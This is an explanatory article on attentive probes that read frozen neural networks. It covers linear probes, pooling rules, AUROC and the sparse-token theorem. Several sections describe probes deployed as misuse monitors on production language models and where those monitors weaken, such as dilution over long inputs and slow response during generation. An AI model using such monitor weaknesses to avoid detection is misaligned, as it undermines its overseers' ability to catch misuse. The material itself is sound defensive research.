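# Attentive probing: reading frozen neural networks with learned queries

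## Frozen representations and linear probes

Attentive probing reads information out of a trained neural network without changing the network. A probe is a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as its input, rather than the original text, image or sound, and returns a label, such as "positive" for a review, "heron" for a photograph or "asks for help with a cyberattack" for a request. The oldest and simplest kind, the linear probe, applies a fixed set of weights to a single vector. An attentive probe also learns how much weight to give each part of the input, which can matter a great deal when the evidence for a label is in three words of a long document or one corner of a picture.

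### Activations and freezing

Most networks that people probe today are transformers, which cut their input into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in a language model, and a square patch of the image in a vision transformer. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, yields 196 tokens. The network passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of d numbers for every token. These vectors are the network's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives d as 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open language model, and 5,120 for two larger Qwen models.

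At any one layer, the activations form a table with N rows, one per token, and d columns. A 100-token prompt to Llama-3.1-8B fills this table with 409,600 numbers. Attention, the transformer's mechanism for moving information between tokens, has already mixed information from other rows into each row. In chat models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last row can draw on the whole text. Image encoders usually don't have this restriction.

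A network is frozen when its weights stay fixed while the probe trains, so training adjusts only the probe's parameters. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network, since a probe measures the network without changing it.

Freezing also saves computation, because an experimenter can run each input through the network once, store the activations, and train any number of probes on the stored copies. *CanViT* (2026) reports linear probes trained this way for five image encoders from the DINOv3 family. Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, trained each type of probe under 25 settings at once, since all 25 could share a single pass through the frozen encoder.

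### What people use probes for

In computer vision, researchers usually use probes to compare encoders, for example to find out whether a newly pretrained image encoder is better than the last one. Fine-tuning, which retrains all the encoder's weights on the test task, gives the highest accuracy, but it takes a lot of compute at current model sizes. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) also points out that fine-tuning measures how good a starting point the encoder is for further training, whereas a probe on a frozen encoder tests the representation as it stands. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for models of retinal images, fits the same kind of probe with the same settings to every encoder so that differences in tuning effort don't affect the comparison, though it notes that other settings could change the ranking where margins are small.

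Other researchers want to know what a model represents. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews many studies of language models in which the label is a linguistic property, but the label can be almost anything. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injects a signal into a language model's activations and trains a nine-way probe, at the last token of the prompt, to identify the injected sentence. It then compares the probe's accuracy with the model's own answer to the same question. This distinguishes whether the information is inside the model from whether the model can report it.

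Probes now also run in production as misuse monitors, as *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the deployment of such monitors on the company's Gemini models. Checking every exchange with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost, whereas a probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed. Anthropic found that linear probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. Probes also need only tens to hundreds of labelled examples, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026).

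### The linear probe

For a yes-or-no label, a linear probe computes a score from one activation x:

s = w · x + b

Here w is a learned weight vector with d entries, like x, and b is a learned offset called the bias. The dot product w · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. With w = (1, −2), the dot product is 3 − 2 = 1 for the activation (3, 1) and 1 − 6 = −5 for the activation (1, 3). For vectors of a given length, the dot product is largest when they point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and most negative when they point in opposite directions, so it measures how well they match. The probe therefore responds only to changes along w, and moving an activation any distance at right angles to w does not change the score.

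The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. A yes-or-no probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,097 parameters (4,096 weights and one bias), against roughly eight billion in the model. When there are more than two classes, the probe has one weight vector and one bias per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

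Training adjusts w and b to give the correct labels high probability. For a linear probe this is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local solution. An even simpler method requires no fitting. It subtracts the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples and uses the difference as w. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, test both methods on the same model.

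In their best-known experiment, Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear probe after each block of layers in ResNet-50, an image classifier. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of validation images. The error was 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every block in between. A later layer computes its activations from an earlier one, so it cannot contain any information about the image that the earlier layer lacked. The error falls because the label becomes easier to extract with a weighted sum, and a linear probe measures how easily that can be done. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum is part of its appeal, since a more powerful probe might do some of the network's processing itself.

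### Error rates and AUROC

Papers on image classification mostly report accuracy, the share of test images for which the probe's top class is correct. A probe used as a monitor needs finer measures, because it raises an alarm when its score exceeds a chosen threshold, and that choice affects two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that set off the alarm, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that do not. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

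Kramár and colleagues report that a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.69% of short cyberattack requests and flagged 1.05% of ordinary coding prompts. At that rate, a million ordinary coding prompts would produce 10,500 false alarms, so the team gave errors on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when choosing thresholds. The false positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless inputs are tested. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 11.41% of innocent cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks.

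AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. As Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) stress in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged.

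This makes AUROC a good measure for comparing probes whose scores are on different scales. It also doesn't depend on how rare the positives are, and *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) relies on this to compare language models that make mistakes at different rates. For a deployed monitor this is a weakness, because when positives are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones.

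Tsatsos gives a case where both measures are needed. Probes for harmful requests, trained on four base models, were applied unchanged to later models that developers had built from those bases. On the benchmark that supplied the training prompts, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded alarming. A monitor with that false positive rate would annoy many people, even if its AUROC stayed stable when the model changed.

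### From many vectors to one

A linear probe takes one vector, but a network produces N of them. Concatenating them is rarely practical. Prompts vary in length, and even for images of fixed size, 196 patches of 768 numbers each would require 150,528 weights per class, with every weight tied to one position in the image. Alain and Bengio faced this problem at the start, because some early layers of another image network, Inception v3, produce a few million numbers per image, enough to make a single probe take up gigabytes. For ResNet-50 they pooled over the height and width of the image, which left one number per channel.

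Every linear probe on a transformer uses a pooling rule to turn N vectors into one, and the experimenter chooses that rule before training begins. Three rules are used most often.

- **The last token.** In a language model that passes information only forward, the final activation can draw on everything before it and can serve as a summary.
- **The mean.** The probe averages the rows of the table. Because the probe is linear, scoring each token and averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging first and scoring once. Every token contributes with weight 1/N.
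- **A summary token.** Many vision transformers add an extra token, written [CLS] for "class", which corresponds to no patch. Attention lets it collect information from all the patches, and the probe then reads its activation alone.

Tsatsos averages over only the last eight tokens of each prompt, and some researchers take the maximum over tokens instead of the mean.

The choice of pooling rule affects the results. Lowe and colleagues read the same frozen encoders with a mean over patches and with the [CLS] token. On iNaturalist 2021, a dataset of plant and animal species, a mid-sized DINOv2 encoder reached 71.4% accuracy with the mean and 80.4% with [CLS]. On ImageNet, whose categories are coarser, the gap for that encoder was only 1.5 points. The rule can also reverse a ranking. On iNaturalist, a mid-sized CrossMAE encoder scored higher than a mid-sized MAE encoder with the mean (38.3%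 against 37.4%) but lower with [CLS] (41.7% against 43.3%). Comparing encoders with linear probes therefore partly measures how well each one suits the pooling rule. Some encoders have no [CLS] token, so a benchmark that covers many models may have to mix rules. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), for example, uses [CLS] for most of its vision transformers and averages for others.

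Language models show no consistent winner either. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than the maximum did in all three models they tried. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), a study of detecting environmental, social and governance themes in text, the last token did best on the environmental task and the maximum on the other two. The mean has a known weakness called dilution, in which a signal present in only a few tokens shrinks when averaged with many uninformative ones. Bajwa and Poesio dropped formatting markers from the pool because they were diluting the signal. These markers were identical in every conversation and made up 53% of the tokens in a training example.

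### Computed weights and the two meanings of "query"

All of these averages and single-token rules set their weights without regard to content. The mean gives every token 1/N, and the last-token rule gives one token everything. The alternative is to compute the weights afresh for each input, and the dot product and the softmax are enough to do it. A dot product between each activation and some reference vector gives every token a score. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

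scores 2, 1, 0 → exponentials 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 → weights 0.67, 0.24, 0.09

Equal scores give every token the same weight, so the pooled result is the ordinary mean. As the gaps between scores widen, more of the weight goes to the highest-scoring token. An attentive probe pools activations with these weights. It learns the reference vector, called the query, from labelled examples along with its other parameters.

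"Query" and "probe" both have a second meaning in related work. In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) aim to predict facts about a whole network, such as what data it was trained on or how well it will do on new data. They feed the network a set of learned inputs, for instance synthetic images, and train a classifier on its responses. Their text calls these inputs "probes", and a figure labels them "Query". The terms "query vector" and "query input" distinguish the two meanings of "query". A query vector is matched against the network's activations and has as many entries as they do, but it never passes through the network. A query input is fed to the network and has the form of an ordinary input, such as an image.

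## The attentive probe with one learned query

In its simplest form, an attentive probe has two learned vectors, a query vector q and a value vector v, each with d entries like the activations. For an input with activations x_1, …, x_N, the probe gives token j the weight

a_j = e^(q · x_j) / (e^(q · x_1) + … + e^(q · x_N))

and then computes the score

s = a_1 (v · x_1) + … + a_N (v · x_N) + b

The logistic function turns s into a probability, as it does for a linear probe. On Llama-3.1-8B the probe has 8,193 parameters, about twice as many as a linear one.

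### What the two vectors do

The value vector v has the same role as w in a linear probe. The value score, v · x_j, is positive if token j is evidence for the label and negative if it is evidence against it. The query score, q · x_j, determines how much weight that evidence gets in the total. The probe needs two vectors because a token can be strong evidence against the label, in which case it should get a large weight and a negative value score.

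After training, both vectors are the same for every input, so the weights vary only because the activations do. In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier of restaurant and other reviews with this kind of weighting and examined the weight it gave the word "good". The weight ranged from about 0 to about 1 and was mostly low in one-star reviews, where "good" may follow "not" or refer to only part of the meal. The query was the same each time, but the activation for "good" depended on the words around it.

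The pooling can also come first. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) average the activations with the weights a_j and then take the dot product of that average with the value vector. As with mean pooling, the result is the same in either order. An attentive probe is therefore a linear probe on a pooled activation, with pooling weights that depend on the input.

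That exception makes the output nonlinear in the activations, because each x_j appears in both the weights and a value score, and the probe multiplies the two. Doubling every activation doubles the value scores but also sharpens the weights, whereas a linear probe's output would just double (leaving b aside).

### A four-token example

Suppose four tokens have value scores −1, −1, −1 and 3, and query scores 0, 0, 0 and 3, with b = 0. The mean of the value scores is 0, so a mean-pooled linear probe is undecided. For the attentive probe, the exponentials of the query scores are 1, 1, 1 and 20.09, which add up to 23.09. The fourth token gets a weight of 20.09 / 23.09 = 0.87 and the others get 0.043 each, so the output is

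0.87 × 3 − 3 × 0.043 ≈ 2.48

or a probability of 0.92. Doubling all four activations gives 5.94, where a linear function would give 4.96.

A second input has the same query scores but every value score reversed, so the fourth token is strong evidence against the label. The table compares five pooling rules on both inputs.

| Pooling rule | Value scores −1, −1, −1, 3 | Value scores 1, 1, 1, −3 |
|---|---|---|
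| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Last token | 3 | −3 |
| Maximum | 3 | 1 |
| Softmax with one vector | 2.79 | 0.98 |
| Attentive | 2.48 | −2.48 |

The last-token rule does well here only because the informative token happens to come last.

### Mean and last-token pooling as special cases

With q = 0, every query score is 0 and every weight is 1/N, so the attentive probe becomes a mean-pooled linear probe. A q with a very large norm puts nearly all the weight on the token with the highest query score, so the probe returns approximately that token's value score. Adding the same constant to every query score has no effect because it cancels in the softmax, so the formula includes a bias only for the values.

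The formula doesn't use position, so shuffling the activations wouldn't change the output. The probe can pick out the last token only if that token's activation is distinctive. In a 2025 post for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, Shabalin and Belrose add a position bias. The query score of token j becomes q · x_j + m j, where m is one more learned number. With q = 0 and m = 5, the last token gets more than 99% of the weight however long the input is, and as m grows the probe approaches a last-token probe. A large negative m selects the first token instead.

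### Differences from similar probes

**Max pooling** takes the highest value score, so its output depends only on the token with the most evidence in favour. In the second column of the table, it ignores the −3. It is also harder to train by gradient descent, which improves a model in small steps that reduce its error, because only the highest-scoring token affects each step. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, give vanishing gradients as one reason to avoid building a model around a maximum. Some papers use "max pooling" for a different operation, which takes the maximum of each of the d entries separately and then fits a linear probe to the result. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that this works poorly on raw activations and noted that individual entries are unlikely to have any special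 meaning.

**Softmax pooling with one vector** is closer. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compare it with the attentive probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, which tests ways to flag conversations where a model's actions could have serious consequences. Each token's score serves as both its value score and its query score. The result is a soft version of the maximum, and it shares the maximum's weakness because a token with a very negative score gets almost no weight. They divide the scores by a temperature of 5 before the softmax, which spreads the weight more evenly. In the first column of the table, that would reduce the output from 2.79 to 0.70.

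**A multilayer probe on each token** replaces v · x_j with the output of a small neural network and then takes the mean. It is also nonlinear, but each token's contribution depends only on its own activation and on N. In an attentive probe, raising one token's weight lowers the others'. If the first token's query score in the example rose from 0 to 3, the output would fall from 2.48 to 0.91, even though no value score had changed. Kramár and colleagues combine the two approaches by passing every activation through a shared multilayer network and applying q and v to its outputs.

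**Self-attention**, the mechanism inside a transformer, computes a query for every token and compares it with the other tokens. For 1,000 tokens, it can produce up to a million scores, and it returns 1,000 new vectors. An attentive probe has one query that belongs to no token, so it computes 1,000 scores and returns one number. It cannot compare tokens with each other, so it treats them as independent. *Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) calls this the main limitation of attention pooling and adds a self-attention step to remove it. The limitation probably matters less for a probe on a transformer, because the frozen network has already run self-attention at every layer below the probe.

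### Training

Training adjusts q, v and b together to give the correct labels high probability. If q stayed fixed, this would be ordinary logistic regression on a pooled activation, which is a convex problem. Learning q as well makes it non-convex, and a case with one-dimensional activations is enough to see why. Suppose a harmful input has the two activations 1 and −1, and a harmless one has 0 and 0. A probe with q = 3 and v = 3 puts nearly all the weight on the activation 1 and outputs 2.99 for the harmful input, before the bias. A probe with q = −3 and v = −3 puts the weight on the activation −1 and also outputs 2.99. Halfway between these two solutions lies q = 0, v = 0, which outputs 0 for everything. In a convex problem, the point halfway between two equally good solutions can never be worse than they are. (The mean can't separate these inputs at all, since both average to 0.)

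The direction of each training step follows from the formula. Raising token j's query score changes the output by

a_j × (value score of token j − current weighted average)

per unit. When a positive example scores too low, training therefore moves q so as to favour tokens whose value scores are above the current average. The factor a_j means that a token with almost no weight has almost no influence on the step, so a probe that starts out concentrated on the wrong tokens may be slow to find the right ones.

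This is a good reason to start q at zero, as EleutherAI does. All tokens then begin with equal weight, so the probe starts as mean pooling and departs from it only as far as fitting the data requires. The value vector v starts at random values. If v were also zero, all the value scores would be equal and q would not change until v had.

Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step, pulls q towards zero and so back towards the mean. Researchers have not agreed on how much to use. CH-Wang and colleagues used none and relied on early stopping, which ends training once performance on held-out data stops improving. EleutherAI tried four settings from 0 to 0.1 for each dataset. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) tried nothing above 0.0001 in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, where they predict from the prompt alone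 whether a model will answer wrongly.

The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the probe's weights, can also distort comparisons. EleutherAI trained its attentive probes with AdamW, a standard optimiser for neural networks, and its linear probes with L-BFGS, which suits smooth convex problems. Mean-pooled probes did better with L-BFGS than with AdamW, so an experiment that uses AdamW for every probe may compare a reasonably trained attentive probe with a badly trained linear one.

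More flexibility doesn't guarantee a better probe. The last-token probe is a special case of an attentive probe with a position bias, so the best attentive probe must fit the training data at least as well. But on one of the two dataset collections that EleutherAI used, attentive probes with eight queries were not clearly more accurate on test data than last-token probes. Training may have failed to find the better solution, or the extra parameters may have fitted noise.

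Because the problem is non-convex, the outcome can depend on the random seed, which sets the starting values. McKenzie and colleagues trained each probe with three seeds to estimate the spread, and Bajwa and Poesio averaged the scores of three attentive probes. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 seeds of each design and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Compared with the median seed, the chosen seed cut the weighted test error by 0.008 on average across designs, though the typical gain was only 0.003. Switching from a mean-pooled linear probe to the best design cut it by 0.039. The seed therefore matters less than the design when designs perform very differently, but a gap of a few thousandths between two probes, each trained once, could easily be due to chance. The seed with the lowest test error was often much better than the chosen one, which suggests that the validation data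 were an imperfect guide.

### Running sums during generation

A monitor may need a new score after every token a model reads or writes. CH-Wang and colleagues, for example, score each token of a response by pooling over the response up to that point. Each new token changes the softmax weights of all the earlier ones. Recomputing the weights every time would take about 500,000 weight calculations for a 1,000-token response, and the total would grow with the square of the length.

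Kramár and colleagues show that none of this is necessary. The new token shrinks all the earlier weights by the same factor, so the probe can keep two running numbers and forget the rest. One is the sum of the exponentials so far, Z, and the other is the weighted average so far, A. When token n arrives, the probe updates them as follows:

Z_n = Z_(n−1) + e^(q · x_n)

A_n = A_(n−1) + (e^(q · x_n) / Z_n) × (v · x_n − A_(n−1))

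In the four-token example, Z is 3 and A is −1 after three tokens. The fourth token raises Z to 23.09 and has a weight of 0.87, so A becomes −1 + 0.87 × (3 − (−1)) = 2.48, the same result as before. In practice the probe stores the logarithm of Z, because the exponentials can grow too large for the computer to represent.

The probe then computes only two dot products and a few additions per token, however long the text is, and can discard each activation after using it. For Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 entries, McKenzie and colleagues count 16,384 operations per token, twice as many as for a mean-pooled probe. Running the same model a second time as a monitor would take about 140 billion operations per token. This method requires q to be constant, so it fails for a probe that stacks several layers of attention pooling.

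### Origins

Attention pooling is older than its use in probes. *Feed-Forward Networks with Attention Can Solve Some Long-Term Memory Problems* (2015) describes a simplified form of attention that reduces a sequence of any length to one vector by taking a weighted average, with plain averaging as the simplest version. Yang and colleagues used attention pooling in their document classifier to combine words into sentences, then sentences into a document. They described their learned vector as a fixed query for the informative word. They also trained the same network with plain averages, which is equivalent to setting the query to zero, and the learned weights did better by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points on all six datasets.

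In multiple-instance learning, one label covers a whole set of items. A pathologist, for instance, may label a tissue image as malignant without marking which patches contain the cancer. Attention had seen only a few limited uses in this field before Ilse and colleagues built a method around it. They objected to the mean and the maximum because both are fixed in advance and can't adapt to the task. Like Yang and colleagues, they passed each item through a small nonlinear layer before scoring it, instead of using a plain dot product. They noted that an earlier system with dot-product attention had done worse than the maximum. Later probes went back to the dot product, perhaps because an extra layer is less useful on top of a large frozen network.

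These classifiers learned their weights along with much or all of the rest of the network. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) instead uses attention pooling on a frozen language model, to test what the model represents about the grammar and meaning of a phrase. The experimenter marks the phrase, a learned attention operator pools the activations inside it, and a two-layer network predicts a label such as the phrase's grammatical role. Since the probe has no access to activations outside the phrase, any information it picks up about the rest of the sentence must come from the frozen model. *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023) describes a version that also learns to mix the model's 12 layers and has a separate attention operator for each phrase when the task involves two.

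CH-Wang and colleagues dropped both the marked phrase and the multilayer classifier. Their probe, published in December 2023, is meant to detect statements in Llama-2-13B's answers that the source text does not support. It uses the formula at the start of this section without the bias. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues used the same formula as a baseline in a paper on sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Probes built on those features had seemed to do well when they used every token and the baselines used only the last one. Adding the attentive probe to the baselines cut the share of datasets on which the sparse autoencoder probes did best from 19.6% to 8.7%. McKenzie and colleagues then tested the attentive probe itself as a monitor, and Shabalin and Belrose added the position bias and several queries.

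Accounts differ on who introduced this probe. McKenzie and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues both credit Kantamneni and colleagues, whose paper EleutherAI calls the earliest appearance it knows of. Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead credit CH-Wang and colleagues, whose paper came 14 months earlier. The two papers give identical formulas, so there is little doubt that they describe the same probe. If the definition were loosened to include any learned attention pooling over a frozen language model, the first examples would be the phrase probes of 2019.

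## Why selecting tokens can beat averaging them, and when it fails

The case for learning a query rests on three premises: only a few of an input's tokens carry evidence for the label, those tokens appear in different places in different inputs, and averaging weakens their evidence relative to the rest of the input. Any of these premises can fail. If a review is enthusiastic from start to finish, most of its tokens carry evidence and the mean is a good summary. If the evidence always sits in the same slot of a template, a linear probe can read that slot directly.

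Averaging can weaken evidence carried by only a few tokens because it shrinks that evidence more than it shrinks the noise, meaning variation in the tokens unrelated to the label. If one token in 1,000 carries the evidence, the mean divides it by 1,000. Independent noise partly cancels in the average, so it shrinks by a factor of only √1,000, or about 32. Relative to the noise, the evidence is then about 32 times weaker than it was in its own token. A probe could use weights 1,000 times larger to restore the evidence to its original size, but those weights would magnify the noise too.

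### The sparse-token theorem

Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, prove a theorem that formalizes this argument. In their model, a negative example consists of L tokens of pure noise, each a vector of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A positive example has the same noise, but with the vector θξ added to R of its tokens, where ξ is a unit vector shared by all positive examples and θ is the strength of the signal. The R tokens vary between examples, and no position is strongly favoured. One case they have in mind is a faint lesion that may appear anywhere in a CT scan.

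They first ask how well three kinds of classifier could do with the best possible parameters, as L grows and R stays fixed.

**The mean-pooled linear classifier** does best when its weight vector points along ξ. The signal in the average is then θR/L. The noise along ξ has a standard deviation of 1 in each token and 1/√L in the average, so the ratio of signal to noise is

θR / √L

If this ratio grows without limit as L increases, the error falls to zero. If the ratio shrinks to zero, the classifier does no better than always guessing the more common class. In between, some error remains, such as 16% when the classes are equally common and the ratio is 2. For fixed R, θ therefore has to grow at least as fast as √L.

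**The flattened linear classifier** concatenates the L tokens and learns separate weights for each position. If it concentrates its weights on one position, it gets the signal there at full strength, but most positive examples have their signal elsewhere. If it spreads its weights evenly, it gets the same ratio as the mean-pooled classifier. It therefore also needs θ of order √L. It needs more data too, because with a squared loss and many training examples, its error from limited data is L times as large as for mean pooling.

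The attentive classifier can work with a much weaker signal. In the proof, q and v both point along ξ and the length of q goes to infinity, so all the weight goes to the token with the highest score along ξ. In a negative example, that score is the largest of L standard normal draws, which is about √(2 ln L) for large L. If θ exceeds √(2 ln L) by any fixed proportion, the error goes to zero as L grows.

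For L = 10,000, √L is 100 and √(log L) is about 3, or 4.3 with the factor of 2 included. If R = 1, θ = 8 and half the inputs are positive, the best mean-pooled classifier gets 48.4% of inputs wrong. A classifier that compares the highest token score with a threshold of 5 raises a false alarm on about 0.3% of negative examples and misses about 0.1% of positive ones. Mean pooling would match this only if θ were about 570.

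In the proof, q and v point the same way, so the classifier returns the highest value score, exactly as a max-pooled linear probe would. The theorem is therefore a good argument for selecting tokens, but not for learning a query separate from the value vector. The argument for a separate query has to come from tasks in which some tokens are strong evidence against the label, which never happens in this model.

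### Why the softmax matters

Barnfield and colleagues also replace the softmax with a function, such as the logistic function, that acts on each token's query score separately and rises from 0 to 1. The advantage disappears, and θ must again be of order √L. A signal token's weight is at most 1, so it adds at most θ to the total. About half the noise tokens have positive scores and keep substantial weights however long q is, so their noise adds up to order √L. With the softmax, a token whose score is far enough above the others reduces all their weights.

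This result depends on the function having no adjustable offset. An offset that grew with L could push the weights of nearly all the noise tokens to zero, and selection would then work without a softmax.

This result doesn't cover linear attention, which uses the raw query scores as weights. With q and v along ξ, linear attention outputs the sum of the squared token scores. The noise in that sum has a standard deviation of √(2L), and each signal token adds about θ², so the signal needs to be of order L^(1/4), which is 10 for L = 10,000. That is much lower than 100, but it still grows much faster than √(log L).

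### Learning the query in two steps

The results so far assume that the classifier already has its ideal parameters. To study learning, Barnfield and colleagues start with q, v and b at zero and take two steps of gradient descent on part of the training data. In the first step, v becomes partly aligned with ξ through the plain average of the tokens, while q stays at zero because all the value scores are zero. In the second step, q moves towards tokens in positive examples whose value scores are above the average for their input. These tend to be the signal tokens. The researchers then freeze q and fit v and b on the rest of the data.

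After those two steps, the cosine similarity between q and ξ approaches 1, where the two vectors point the same way, as the number of training examples per dimension grows. Simulations with d = 1,000 closely match the theory. In a test with ten tokens, one of them carrying a signal of strength 5, the attentive classifier had a lower test error than both linear classifiers.

The query can also end up pointing away from the signal. In negative examples, a token with an above-average value score is misleading, so these examples push q in the opposite direction. Whether they outweigh the positive examples depends on the loss function, the class balance and the step sizes. With too little data or badly chosen step sizes, q aligns poorly with ξ and the attentive classifier can do worse than mean pooling, even with unlimited data for fitting v and b.

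The learning results assume a fixed L while d and the number of examples grow, so they don't show that training finds the √(log L) solution in long inputs. The initial alignment of v with ξ weakens as 1/√L, which suggests that the first training steps get harder as inputs get longer.

### How real activations differ

Tokens from the same document share a topic and a style, so their noise is not independent, as the theorem assumes. Even if the noise in any two tokens has a correlation of only 0.01, the noise in the average of 10,000 tokens is ten times what it would be under independence. The theorem therefore overstates how well mean pooling works.

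The example also overstates the benefit of selection because it assumes normally distributed noise. Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution, so the highest of 10,000 noise scores is only about 4. A long, harmless discussion of software vulnerabilities may contain many tokens that look like part of an attack, and a probe that selects the highest-scoring tokens will pick them. The figures of 100 and 3 are therefore a poor guide to how much a query will help on real data.

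A more basic objection is that the frozen transformer may already have selected the relevant evidence. Its attention layers can move evidence from anywhere in a prompt to the last token, where a linear probe can read it without pooling. If they do this well, the evidence is in a predictable position. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes that detect a language model's errors, tries both the last token and the mean at every layer, because deeper models may spread the error signal over many positions. It chooses between them empirically, which seems sensible because the better option could differ between layers of the same model.

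### Dilution

In the theorem, the query's norm can be as large as needed for each L. A trained probe has one fixed query, so it may fail on inputs longer than those in its training data.

The four-token example from the previous section had three background tokens, with value scores of −1 and query scores of 0, and one informative token that scored 3 on both. The informative token got 87% of the weight and the output was 2.48. With 999 background tokens instead of three, the exponentials add up to 999 + 20.09 = 1,019.09. The informative token now gets 2% of the weight, and the output is

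0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 1 ≈ −0.92

The probe's output has changed from yes to no, although the evidence is the same. To get half the attention weight, the informative token would need a query score of ln 999 ≈ 6.9 with 999 background tokens, and 13.7 with 900,000.

More generally, if R tokens share one query score and the other L − R share a lower one, the R tokens get half the weight when the gap between the scores is ln((L − R)/R). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derive the same kind of logarithmic requirement for attention inside language models. The required gap grows slowly with input length, so a probe trained on long inputs can easily learn it. Training only on short inputs does little to widen the gap beyond what those inputs require.

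Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that dilution is unavoidable when scores are bounded. If the highest and lowest scores differ by δ, no token among n can have a weight above e^δ/n. They also show that scores are bounded in any transformer with a finite vocabulary, so every softmax head in it must spread its weight thinly given enough tokens. They trained a small model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp at that size but became more uniform as they repeatedly doubled the number of items.

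This matters for the last-token objection, because a last-token probe relies on the frozen network's own attention to gather the evidence. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in Gemma 2B, a small open language model, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average over heads was 5.69, which lets a single token get at most about 7% of a head's attention weight. The largest value was 14.78, enough for one token to get almost all of it. Some heads could therefore still pick out a single token at this length, but most probably could not, so evidence may be diluted before a last-token probe reads it.

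### Remedies, and cases where dilution does little harm

One remedy is to scale the scores with the length of the input. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the scores by a constant times log N before the softmax, where N is the number of tokens. If the constant is chosen so that the scores in the four-token example don't change, the informative token's query score rises from 3 to about 15 at 1,000 tokens, and that token gets nearly all the weight.

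Another is to replace the softmax with α-entmax, a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* reports that the score gap it needs doesn't depend on the number of tokens. With one informative token and α = 1.5, a gap of 2 is enough, so the gap of 3 in the example would work with any number of background tokens. Both methods come from work on attention inside language models. In a probe, they would help only if the informative tokens have the highest query scores.

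Dilution matters less when the background tokens have value scores near zero. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) makes this point about transformers, where the value matrix can remove the irrelevant tokens' contribution and a later normalisation step can restore the scale of what is left. If the background value scores were 0 instead of −1, the output for 1,000 tokens would be 0.06, small but still positive. A probe usually has no normalisation step after pooling, so a fixed alarm threshold could still be too high, although AUROC could stay high, at least among inputs of similar length.

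The same arithmetic makes a monitor slow to respond when it updates its score during generation. After 999 background tokens, an informative token with a query score of 3 moves the running output by only 0.08. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) reports a similar problem with plain averages over long reasoning traces, where the running mean responds less and less to new tokens. The paper's alternative method keeps the highest value so far in each entry of the activation and applies a learned classifier to these maxima, so the score can still rise or fall.

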